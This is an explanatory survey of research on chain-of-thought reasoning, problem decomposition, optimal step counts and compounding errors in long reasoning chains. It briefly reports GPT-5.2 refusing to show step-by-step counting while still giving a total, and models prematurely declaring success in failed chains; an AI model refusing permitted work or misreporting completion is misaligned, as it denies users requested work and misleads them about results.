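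The majority problem asks whether a list of bits contains more ones than zeros. Suppose a model must summarize the first 50 bits of a 101-bit list in three bits. There are only eight possible summaries, but the first part can contain anywhere from 0 to 50 ones, so two first parts with different counts must share a summary. Some ending gives a majority of ones when added to one of them but not the other. The model cannot tell the two resulting lists apart, so it gets one of them wrong. Looking up a few individual bits doesn't help, because the full proof builds lists in which those bits are the same. Deciding whether the number of ones is odd or even is easy, however, because one bit is enough to summarize the first part.

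This difficulty differs in kind from the one in the cup game. A circuit can solve majority with a single majority gate, so theorems about depth give no reason to think a model needs written steps for it.

With written steps, a BAPO with fixed limits can solve hard problems too, because each token needs only a little information. Tomlinson and colleagues proved minimum lengths for three of them by constructing pairs of inputs that look identical to the model at every step of its chain:

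| Problem | Question | Tokens that any method needs | Tokens used by a known method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Are there more ones than zeros among n bits? | Proportional to n | n log n |
| Triplet matching | Do two of n numbers add up, with the last one, to a multiple of m? | Proportional to n | n |
| Reachability | Does a path of one-way links lead from one point to another? | Proportional to the number of links | Number of points squared |

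(The known methods obey an extra restriction, without which a BAPO could solve any problem by copying out its input.) For all three problems, any fixed limit on chain length will be too low once the input is long enough. Some hard problems don't need longer chains for longer inputs. When each entry in a list points to another entry and the task is to follow the pointers k times, k tokens are enough, however long the list is.

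Tomlinson and colleagues then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, on 500 examples of each problem at each of six sizes, from 5 to 101 items. In the majority lists, the number of ones and the number of zeros always differed by one. With reasoning switched off, accuracy quickly fell to chance as the problems grew. At every other reasoning setting, accuracy was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the largest majority and matching problems, but its accuracy on the larger majority lists fell to about 75%.

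The growth fits the theory, but it does not show that the models needed all those tokens. When the researchers switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked it to write exactly 200 words of reasoning in its answer, it was still nearly perfect on the largest matching and reachability problems. It did worse with 50 or 100 words.

### Do models use the splits that exist?

The theorems about written steps all prove that some setting of a transformer's weights can carry out a given method, but training may never find that setting. Even a model that can use a good split may not do so.

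Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to solve the majority problem by counting one bit at a time in its answer. Sometimes it kept a running tally for all 25 bits. At other times it jumped straight to a total, or wrote that it could not provide step-by-step counting and then gave a total anyway. Its accuracy was poor. The researchers suspect that the refusals come from OpenAI's efforts to keep the model's internal reasoning private. If so, they are weak evidence about its ability to count. On triplet matching, however, GPT-5.2 often adopted the method from the researchers' proof when told only to "think step by step".

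Feng and colleagues tested whether training finds the right weights. Small transformers trained on written solutions learned their tasks and could even handle longer inputs than they had trained on, while models trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. But the written solutions followed a procedure that the researchers had designed for each task.

The best-known counterevidence is *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023). In their early 2023 tests, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and ChatGPT 55%. They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. The same thing happened when they trained it on written-out long multiplication, and training long after its scores levelled off did not help.

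Correct answers were more common when the partial calculations had appeared in the training data. On four-digit by two-digit multiplication problems, a size the model had not trained on, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns they had seen and had not learned a general method. They also argued that errors would accumulate in long calculations. But they acknowledged that transformers can in theory multiply, so they had found a failure of learning.

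They went on to suggest that instructing a model to work step by step could not overcome this. That prediction has aged badly. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested later models on a different set of multiplication problems and checked the first 15 significant digits of each answer:

| Model | Minimal or no reasoning | Maximal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
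| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% |

The problems differ from those in *Faith and Fate*, so the scores cannot be compared directly with GPT-4's 59%. GPT-5 multiplied almost perfectly when it could reason at length, but it was the weakest of the four models when it could not. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest without much reasoning and improved the least with more, although it could also have used long multiplication.

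## When does splitting a problem help, and when does it hurt?

Splitting a problem tends to help when a model solves the parts much more reliably than the whole and can combine their answers without adding mistakes. It can hurt when the model has to follow a very long procedure, or when someone imposes a split on a model that would have solved the problem without it.

### Varied problems and long proofs

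*Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) found that, on a large set of logic problems, writing out steps helped models less on problems that need many steps than on those that need few. This is surprising, because written steps let a model do more work in sequence.

In one study, researchers generated over 23 million statements in propositional logic, such as "p implies (p or q)", and trained models to judge whether each one is always true. For every statement, a program searched for a proof and recorded each stage, including dead ends. The depth of a family of statements is the number of distinct stages in the search before it reaches a verdict. Its breadth is the number of different statements of a given size, ignoring variable names. The paper's title compares broad, shallow families to a boule (a round loaf) and narrow, deep ones to a baguette.

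Tong and colleagues started from open language models and trained two versions of each. One version learned to give only the verdict, and the other learned to write out the whole search first. Both trained on the statements with shorter proofs in each family, then took a test on the longer ones. These are the results for the largest Qwen2.5-Coder models they trained, with 7 billion parameters for the pigeonhole family and 32 billion for the others:

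| Family | Shape | Verdict only | Search, then verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mix of "and", "or" and "implies" | Broad, shallow | 78.6% | 88.3% |
| Only "implies" | Broad, shallow | 34.8% | 76.4% |
| Does p occur in a long list joined by "or"? | Narrow | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Must two pigeons share a hole? | Narrow, very deep | 83.4% | 36.6% |

On the pigeonhole statements, the models that answered directly scored 47 points higher on average, and Tong and colleagues report a largest gap of 50 points. Both kinds of model did well on new statements of the lengths they had trained on, so the gap comes from how they handle longer ones.

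Most of the lost accuracy came from unfinished searches. About half of the pigeonhole traces reached no verdict within the 32,000-token limit, which counted as a wrong answer. Of those that finished, roughly 72% were right. In one published example, the model reproduced the correct search for several thousand tokens, then numbered a stage 100 instead of 59 and never finished. The models that answered directly recognized all the true statements and 81% of the false ones, so their high score doesn't come from always guessing "false", although 87% of the test statements were false.

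The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?*, a summary that Tong and Çakar wrote in November 2026, proposes that long traces dilute the information needed for the right answer. This explanation comes from a simpler task, in which symbols are arranged in several separate lines and a one-layer model has to determine whether two of them belong to the same line. The version with a trace first lists the other symbols in the second symbol's line, so it only has to check whether the first symbol is in the list. But the model averages over everything in its context, so the one symbol that matters makes up a smaller share of the average as the list gets longer. Doubling the width of the network doubles the length of line that a direct model, which answers without a trace, can learn, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 for a model with traces. With many lines, the model with traces does better, because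 the listing method works equally well on new pairs, while the direct model learns patterns that fit only the pairs it has seen.

However, dilution may not have caused the errors in the logic experiment. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks may involve different mechanisms, and that their error counts for the logic problems point strongly to the endless searches as the cause.

The experiment is weak evidence about frontier models. The models were fairly small and learned to copy one fixed search procedure, while a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning can find a shorter method or abandon a bad one. The narrow families may also have suited direct answers unusually well. Checking whether p occurs in a list takes a single lookup, but the written search turns it into a long series of steps. The 51,000 pigeonhole statements come from only 36 sets of conditions with the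 parentheses moved around, so a direct model might learn to recognize them. On the majority problem, by contrast, GPT-5.2 did far better with reasoning than without. Tong and colleagues expect that for problems that are both broad and deep, improving long traces will be more practical than abandoning them. Their result mainly suggests that a long explicit procedure can be a poor way to solve a problem that has a short solution.

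### What happens when someone supplies the split?

A more direct test is to give a model a correct split and compare the result with its unaided answer. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven kinds of task. The model answered each part separately, and in most tasks a fixed rule then joined the answers. The models were small and gave their unaided answers without a long chain of thought. The models for the puzzles had 14 million parameters, and those for the Bash commands (instructions to a computer's command line), Python programs and questions were versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

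| Task | One part | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route through 2–13 rooms | One room | 0.0% | 88.6% |
| Sum of two numbers of 8–23 digits | A block of 3–7 digits | 0.0% | 23.2% |
| Longest run of one symbol among 11–83 symbols | A block of about 10 symbols | 59.8% | 87.9% |
| Pipeline of 2–6 Bash commands | One command | 5.2% | 94.9% |
| Five operations on a string of letters | One operation | 0.0% | 77.3% |
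| Python program with three functions | One function | 3.3% | 92.2% |
| Question that links two facts (9B model) | One fact | 43.1% | 63.4% |
| Question that links four facts (9B model) | One fact | 38.3% | 43.9% |

(For the longest run, the split score comes from a retrained copy of the model, which scored 54.2% when it answered directly.)

The splits helped on every task, in several cases raising a model's accuracy from near zero to around 90%. Addition gained the least among the puzzles because of the rule for joining the parts, which adds each block of digits separately and writes the sums side by side. For 1133 + 2244, this gives 33 and 77, which correctly join to make 3377. For 1160 + 2245, it gives 33 and 105, so the answer comes out as 33105 instead of 3405, because the rule does not carry the 1 into the next block. Only 23.3% of the test sums had no carry between blocks, and the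 split method solved 23.2% of all the sums, so the model was adding the blocks correctly almost every time.

Shin and colleagues turn this into a condition. Let ε be the probability that the model gets at least one part wrong, and ξ the probability that the rule gives a wrong result even when all the parts are right. The split method then fails at most ε + ξ of the time, so it is certain to beat the direct answer if

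ε + ξ < the error rate of the direct answer.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since two mistakes sometimes cancel out. It doesn't assume that mistakes in different parts are independent. If problems have ten parts each and the model gets each part right 90% of the time, it can still solve 90% of the problems if all its mistakes fall on the other 10%. It can also solve none of them, if every problem contains one mistake.

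This helps explain the modest gains on questions that link facts. For the model with 2 billion parameters, splitting added 28 points on two-fact questions and 15 on four-fact questions. For the model with 9 billion, it added 20 points on two-fact questions and 6 on four-fact questions. A stronger model gains less because it makes fewer errors when it answers directly, and questions with more parts gain less because there are more places to fail.

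In frontier models, the gain from giving the model a ready-made split can disappear. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, gave nine models 1,433 factual questions from six datasets, with no documents to consult. They wrote a split for each question with the help of a language model and checked every one by hand. For instance, to find which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital, the model first lists the founding members, then names their capitals, then picks the northernmost.

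They compared direct answers with two ways of using the split. In the "assistive" version, the model received all the sub-questions at once and answered them in a single call. In the "incremental" version, it answered each sub-question in a separate call without seeing the original question. Here are the results for six of the nine models, averaged over the six datasets with equal weight. The last two columns show the change in percentage points:

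| Model | Direct accuracy | Assistive | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 20.9% | +10.7 | +14.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 32.1% | +11.0 | +12.1 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 40.2% | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9% | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 | −3.7 |

The largest gain was 29.3 points, for Qwen2.5 on the Bamboogle dataset. On the same questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 8.1 points with the assistive prompt. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that frontier models have already learned to make such splits internally. That seems likely, especially for GPT-5.1, which ran at medium reasoning effort and so could reason through the question even in the "direct" condition. Supplying a split added almost nothing to what the model could already work out itself. Separate calls did slightly worse, perhaps because the model no longer had the context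 of the whole question.

Splitting was still useful for catching errors, because when the direct and split answers disagree, the direct one is often wrong. For Llama 3.3 on Bamboogle, checking for disagreement caught 90% of the wrong direct answers, compared with 37% for asking the model whether it was sure.

### Hints that become a habit

A split given to a model need not be a full plan. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write sub-questions as hints for maths problems. They rewarded this model when a second model, the solver, used the hints and got the right answer at least once in several attempts. The hints were usually two sub-questions totalling 50 to 60 tokens and did not contain the answer.

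Adding the hints to the prompt raised the solver's accuracy without changing the solver. On four sets of maths problems, it solved an average of 38.2% at least once in several attempts, compared with 34.2% when the hints came from a model that had not been trained to write them.

The researchers then continued to train the solver by reinforcement learning, with hints in every prompt during both training and testing. For about 100 steps, it outperformed a solver that received hints only occasionally, but then it stopped improving and fell behind. Chen and colleagues conclude that it had come to rely on the hints and stopped exploring other approaches.

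Chen and colleagues' method uses hints only for problems that the solver usually fails. When a hint leads to a correct solution, the solver is trained to write that solution from the question alone. On eight sets of problems, tested without hints, this training raised the average score from 20.9% to 26.5%, compared with 23.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The gains are modest, and the model was a 7-billion-parameter one from 2024. Training a model to imitate written solutions lowered the average to 18.3%, and adding the sub-questions to those solutions did not help (17.7%). They suggest that splitting a problem and solving it may be quite different abilities.

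### How finely should a problem be split?

A sum such as 1+2+3+4+5+6+7 contains six additions. A model can do them one at a time in six steps, or three at a time in two steps. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used sums like this in *When More is Less* to study the best number of steps. As the number of steps increased, accuracy rose at first and then fell.

Their derivation treats each step as two acts, choosing the next sub-question and answering it. Suppose the model chooses wrongly with probability σ and answers wrongly with probability E. If these are the same at every step, the probability that all N steps are right is

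A(N) = [(1 − σ)(1 − E)]ᴺ.

Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step smaller, which lowers E. But each step also adds a risk σ of choosing the wrong sub-question, however easy that sub-question is to answer.

Some invented numbers show how this produces a peak. Suppose a task has 24 additions, σ is 1%, and a step that covers t additions goes wrong with probability t²/1000:

| Steps | Additions per step | Accuracy on the whole task |
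|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 72% |
| 4 | 6 | 83% |
| 8 | 3 | 86% |
| 12 | 2 | 84% |
| 24 | 1 | 77% |

When the errors are small, the total error in this example is about Nσ + aT²/N, where N is the number of steps, T is the number of additions and a is 1/1000. This error is smallest at N = T√(a/σ), which is between seven and eight steps here. The best number of steps is therefore higher for a longer task and lower for a stronger model, which has a smaller a. Cutting a to a quarter of its value halves the best number of steps.

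Wu and colleagues observed both effects in small models they trained on sums. They found that the best step size grows with the length of the task. Their theory assumes that σ rises with T because it is harder to pick out the right part of a longer expression. In the invented example, a higher σ also favors larger steps. For sums with 24 additions, one of their models scored 96% with 5 steps, 94% with 8, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. Reinforcement learning gradually moved the model towards five steps, although the reward depended only on the final answer.

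They then looked for the same pattern in the Qwen2.5 models, using 30 hard competition questions for each model and 60 solutions of varied length to each question. The best length was 14 steps for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and 4 steps for the one with 72 billion. For the largest model, accuracy at the longest lengths was up to 40 points below the best. This evidence is weaker than that from sums because solutions to a real question differ in more than length, and a solution may be long because the model had already made a mistake.

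Other experiments support parts of this account. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) reports that the best reasoning length rises with difficulty in three smaller Qwen2.5 models, and *Critical Thinking* (2025) found that accuracy peaks at some length across ten logic and tracking tasks and a range of models. None of this evidence gives a step count for a model from late 2026. If the pattern holds, a step count that suited a 2024 model would be too high for a stronger one.

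Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, derive a best depth in a different way. They treat a problem as a choice among many possible answers, and a chain of thought as a series of smaller choices. Under their assumptions, the error in a choice among m options grows as m^(2/d), where d is the number of dimensions in which the inputs effectively vary, and the errors of successive choices add up. With 64 possible answers and d = 3, a direct choice has an error of 64^(2/3) = 16 units. Other ways of dividing the choice give:

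- two choices among 8 options each: 8 units;
- three choices among 4: about 7.6 units;
- six choices among 2: about 9.5 units.

The best number of options per choice is e^(d/2), or about 4.5 in this case. With only 4 possible answers, splitting the problem into two choices between 2 options gives a larger error than choosing directly among all 4 (3.2 units against 2.5), so a small enough problem is better solved in one step. This fits reports that long reasoning can hurt performance on very simple tasks.

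The theory is hard to apply in practice because the formulas are upper bounds on the error and the best number of options depends steeply on d. At d = 20, it would be about 22,000. But the theory does challenge the habit of measuring a problem's difficulty by the length of its chain of thought. According to Nadgir and colleagues, a long chain does not by itself mean that a problem is hard, and the maximum gain from splitting depends on d and the number of possible answers.

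Chen and colleagues conclude that vague hints make it more likely that at least one of several attempts succeeds, while detailed hints are better when there is only one attempt. In one of the problems they used, a class has 50 students, of whom 28 take part in a maths contest, 21 belong to a science club and 6 do neither, and the task is to find how many do both. Their preferred model wrote two vague sub-questions as hints, about how to apply set theory and how to set up equations. A version with a different reward wrote out almost the whole solution, ending with 49 − 44 = 5.

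### A correct split can still be the wrong one

A split can be logically valid and still not suit the model that has to use it. Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues studied this in *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026), using two models that write short programs together. The decomposer proposes an intermediate result, and the synthesizer writes the piece of code that should produce it.

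In one example, the program has to turn the list [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4], which it can do by subtracting 2 from every number, keeping the positive results and doubling them. The first intermediate result should be [7, −1, 2, −2, −1]. A decomposer trained only to imitate such reference splits proposed [7, 0, 2, 3, −1]. Three of the five numbers are right, so ordinary training counts the list as nearly correct. But it is useless to the synthesizer, because no available operation produces it. For example, an operation that changes each number by a fixed rule cannot turn one 1 into 0 and the other into −1.

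Zenkner and colleagues added a second training signal, which rewards the decomposer when its proposed split makes the synthesizer more likely to write the correct code. The synthesizer then wrote correct code more often, even though the new decomposer matched the reference splits less often. With the new splits, the same synthesizer also solved some tasks that it could not solve with the reference splits. Fewer than 2% of those solutions matched the reference program.

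The reference splits were still useful for training. Without them, the decomposer produced degenerate proposals, and success on whole tasks fell below 20% in a single test run. The new signal made no difference on a set of string problems where the order of the steps was fixed, which left the decomposer little to choose.

This makes the results for frontier models harder to interpret. Madhwal and colleagues made sure their splits were correct, but those splits may not have been the best ones for GPT-5.1. This also suggests caution about training models of every size on the same written solutions, a practice Wu and colleagues criticize for similar reasons.

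### Conditions for a good split

These experiments suggest four things to check before imposing a split on a model.

The model should be able to solve each part reliably on its own. In the room puzzle, Shin and colleagues compared models with different amounts of initial training. A model that found the right route through a single room 99.4% of the time got 1.2% of joined two-room routes wrong, while one that managed a single room 79.9% of the time got 38.1% wrong. This is easy to check in advance by giving the model a sample of the parts to solve.

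Splitting works better when the parts depend less on one another. A model can write each command in a Bash pipeline from its own description, and the split method still reached 92.9% on pipelines of six commands. In the four-fact questions, each sub-question can contain the answer to an earlier one. When the 9-billion-parameter model worked through these to produce training examples, its error rate rose from 13% at the first step to 25%, 28% and finally 39%. Dependence explains only part of the rise, because the tasks differ in other ways and the model must also answer the original question in the last step.

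The answers to the parts should be easy to combine correctly. Bash commands need only a pipe symbol between them, while sums need a rule that handles carries. One can test a rule by applying it to parts whose correct answers are already known. If the combined answer is still wrong, the fault is in the rule, and a model that solves the parts better will not fix it.

Finally, the model must have the necessary facts. In a sample of cases where frontier models' direct and assistive answers disagreed, Madhwal and colleagues found that both answers were wrong 67% of the time. On MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that link several facts, splitting added at most 4 points for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to rely on memory. When Shin and colleagues supplied passages containing the facts, splitting added 20 points for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on two-fact questions from the same dataset.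 This comparison is rough because the models and the selection of questions differ. But when a fact is missing, looking it up is likely to help more than dividing the question further.

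## Do small errors add up until a long chain fails?

Small errors do add up if every step has to be right and the model never fixes a mistake. The chance of a flawless run then shrinks with each step, so even a very accurate model fails once the chain is long enough. Experiments on simple, repetitive tasks come fairly close to this pattern, though some models fail after a handful of steps and others only after more than 2,000. The pattern fits less well on the longer, more varied work that people give to AI agents.

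### Multiplying step accuracies

Step accuracy is the probability p that a model gets a single step right. If p is the same at every step, errors are independent, and the model never corrects them, the probability of getting n steps right in a row is pⁿ.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun made this argument in 2023, about tokens rather than steps, with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" ("autoregressive" means that they write one token at a time). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the argument into a formula for horizon length, the number of steps H that a model can complete without error at a chosen success rate s. Setting p^H equal to s and taking logarithms gives

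H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Step accuracy | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

LeCun concluded that long chains are fragile. A model that gets 99% of its steps right fails on almost two-thirds of 100-step chains, and it has a 99% chance of success only when the chain is a single step.

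Sinha and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from the same formula. When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% adds 69 steps, and raising it again to 99.75% adds about 139 more. Progress would appear to slow on a test of single steps, even while the length of task the model could finish kept doubling.

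The argument that small errors add up doesn't require the errors to be fully independent. The chance of a flawless run depends only on how likely each step is to be right when all the earlier ones were right, so what a model does after its first mistake doesn't affect that chance. The argument does require that every step matters and that step accuracy holds steady as the chain grows. It also requires that the model not correct its mistakes, but reasoning models often do.

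### Does every token matter?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that most tokens are easy to predict from the words around them and that only a few decide whether an answer is right. They cite a measurement in which about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context. If k of the n tokens are decisive and have an error rate a, and the rest have a much lower error rate b, then

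P(correct) ≈ (1 − a)ᵏ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The chance that a long text is right depends heavily on how many of its tokens could be wrong. If every token has a 1% error rate, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 0.004% chance of being right. If only 90 of the tokens carry that risk and the others are never wrong, the chance is 40%.

But the decline is still exponential if the decisive share stays at 9%. A text of 10,000 tokens would have 900 decisive ones and a 0.01% chance of being right. To escape exponential decay, Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that k grows more slowly than n:

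- If k grows with the logarithm of n, the chance of success falls only as a power of n.
- If k grows with the square root of n, the chance falls faster than that but still more slowly than exponentially.
- If k stops growing at some point, so does the risk, and a longer text is no less reliable.

They don't measure how k grows in a chain of reasoning, and they acknowledge that their framework synthesizes other people's results without fitting curves. At one point they also say that the framework predicts a stable share of decisive tokens, which would mean that k grows in proportion to n. The other tokens need to be almost perfect as well. In the example with 1,000 tokens, an error rate of 0.1% on the other 910 would cut the chance of success from 40% to 16%.

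The objection to multiplying error rates is sound when the rates are per token, because a model can word a sentence in many ways without affecting the answer. Multiplying over tokens therefore greatly overstates the risk of failure. The objection is weaker when the rates are per step, especially in a calculation where each result feeds into the next.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which the result depends on every step and the model doesn't have to plan. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 45 and "chair" is −12, the correct totals after those two words are 45 and 33. Because the model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary),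 any failure must come from execution.

Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes so far. Turn accuracy is the share of turns in which the model changes the total by the right amount, even if the total was already wrong. For example, if the model has 50 where it should have 45, and then correctly subtracts 12, that turn counts as correct.

They tested Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 in sizes from 4 to 32 billion parameters, with one word per turn and no chain of thought. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, fewer than half of the runs were still flawless after 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for the share of flawless runs to fall below half. Falling that far in 15 turns corresponds to a constant accuracy of about 95.5%, well below the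 model's first-turn accuracy.

Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on, so p was not constant even on this very uniform task. Larger models lasted much longer, although the smaller ones had all the knowledge the task required.

### Self-conditioning

Accuracy might fall because the context gets longer, or because the context fills up with the model's own mistakes, which lead it to make more. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues wrote fake histories of earlier turns, set the fraction of wrong answers in them, and measured the model's accuracy on turn 100.

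Both explanations were partly right. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone had an effect. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, were almost perfect on turn 100 after an error-free history. But all of these models, large and small, did worse the more errors the history contained. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since the most likely continuation of a text full of errors contains more errors.

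Flawless runs become rare because of the chain's length, not self-conditioning, since the model has no errors to read until it makes one. Self-conditioning determines how bad a run becomes after the first mistake, so it matters most in tasks where a few errors are tolerable or the model could still recover.

Qwen3 models stopped self-conditioning when they wrote a chain of thought before each answer. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Models not trained to reason this way still self-conditioned when prompted to write out their steps. Asking models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem, but deleting the earlier turns helped.

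Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce a right answer instead of a likely continuation. Or the models may have been less exposed to their earlier output, since Qwen3 drops the chains of thought from earlier turns, and the chains the researchers read did not refer back to earlier answers. If the second reason is the main one, the finding provides little evidence about a single long chain of thought, where all the model's earlier mistakes remain in its context. The experiment did not test that case, because it put errors only in the answers to earlier turns.

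### How many steps fit in one answer?

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and asked for the total. They searched for the largest number of words that a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. None of the models they tested could handle more than six when they had to answer directly, including DeepSeek V3 with its 670 billion parameters. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed over 100. These are the figures for four other reasoning models from 2025, along with the error rate that the simple formula implies:

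| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

The last column is only a conversion, because a model can group the numbers in any way and check its work before answering. Sinha and colleagues also note that such a sum does not have to be computed in sequence. A model therefore needs a high score here to do long, exact work, but a high score does not guarantee that it can.

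In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) examined the shape of the decline by testing five models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. One task was to add n numbers between 0 and 100, with n ranging from 2 to 500 and 100 problems at each size. The others were checking whether brackets match, deciding whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even, and finding the item at a given position in a list.

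On addition, success fell approximately exponentially with n towards a floor. The part of the success rate above the floor shrank by a factor of e, or about 2.7, each time n grew by an amount ν that depended on the model. ν was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. Ignoring the floor, this is equivalent to a step accuracy of 96.3% for the smallest model and 99.7% for the largest.

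So a difference of less than four percentage points per number gives the largest model about 14 times the range, though it has 47 times as many parameters. According to the fitted curve, doubling a model's size extends its range on addition by about 61%.

This is good support for pⁿ as a description of reasoning models on uniform tasks. But Laber and colleagues chose an exponential curve in advance, and a close fit doesn't prove that the models fail by making independent errors at a constant rate.

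### Is there a ceiling at about 30 steps?

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim that the transformer architecture sets a limit on exact reasoning. Their main test is a puzzle in which the model turns one ordering of a list into another by swapping neighbouring items. For example, three swaps turn [3, 1, 4, 2, 5] into [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The model writes each swap and the resulting list. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it.

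Across twelve models, accuracy dropped below 50% at depths between 19 and 31. The depth was 22 for GPT-4o, 27 for Claude Opus 4.5, 29 for R1 and 31 for o3-mini. Guo and colleagues report about the same range for seven other kinds of task, including tracing program variables and planning database queries.

Guo and colleagues explain the decline with an error rate that rises along the chain. For GPT-4o, the fitted rate starts at 2% and grows by 0.1 percentage points with each step. A constant rate of 2% would give a 50% horizon of 35 steps, but the growth cuts it to 22. At depth 30 the formula predicts 35% accuracy, and GPT-4o scored 34%. This match is limited evidence for the formula because the error rates were fitted to the same accuracy curve.

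Guo and colleagues also found that errors cluster. A step was wrong 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% of the time after a wrong one. This resembles self-conditioning, but as they recognize, it does not explain the horizon. A constant error rate of 3.1% already gives a 50% horizon of 22 steps. If the same number of errors were spread evenly, slightly fewer 22-step runs would be flawless (48% instead of 50%).

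The main evidence for a ceiling is that several interventions did little to help. On puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, encouraging the models to reason for longer added about one percentage point. Telling them the exact number of swaps added four to seven points, and training an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 5,000 perfect solutions added 0.9. When the models could call a program that solves such puzzles, they scored 76–94%, up from 17–42% without it.

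An architectural ceiling does not follow from this, for several reasons:

- The training experiment used one small model and one small dataset. It shows that this training did not fix the problem, while a different method or more data might.
- The horizon rose from 19–20 steps in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to 28 in those with 70 or 72 billion. Guo and colleagues relate this to the width of the network, but they have only four data points, and the number of parameters explains them equally well.
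- They ran o3 and o3-mini at medium effort and describe the horizons of the reasoning models as lower bounds.
- Their own theory puts the capacity of an attention layer far above what the puzzles need. They suggest that attention spreads out as the chain grows, but their measurements of this account for only about 11% of the rise in errors. They call the missing link between the capacity theorem and the error rates an open problem.

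The horizons may also be imprecise. Llama 3.3 70B's listed horizon is 28 steps, six more than GPT-4o's, yet it scored lower on the puzzles deeper than 20 swaps (24.6% against 28.3%).

R1's results depend heavily on the task. It reached 29 steps at 50% accuracy on these puzzles, but over 100 at 80% accuracy on the running sum. The puzzles are harder because the model has to find the swaps as well as carry them out, and has to track up to 16 items instead of one total. In a sample of failed chains from all the tasks, 21% ended because the model declared success too early, which is a different problem from small errors adding up.

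The results are still good evidence that these models were unreliable at exact work over a few dozen steps. The advice to use a program for such work holds whether or not a ceiling exists, because the program did better at every depth. Its advantage would probably be smaller on tasks where a program can't do all the work perfectly, as it did on this puzzle.

### Measuring length in human time

It is hard to predict how many steps an agent will need to write software or do research online. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, therefore measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR reported in 2025 that the time horizon of the leading models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. By the formula above, each doubling requires a smaller gain in step accuracy than the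 one before.

To find the horizon h, METR fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how sharply success falls. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler reading of METR's data in 2025, in which an agent has a constant hazard. This means that it runs the same risk of failing in each minute of human working time, provided that it has not failed already. The chance of success is then 2^(−t/h), and h is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. This is the pⁿ argument again, with minutes in place of steps.

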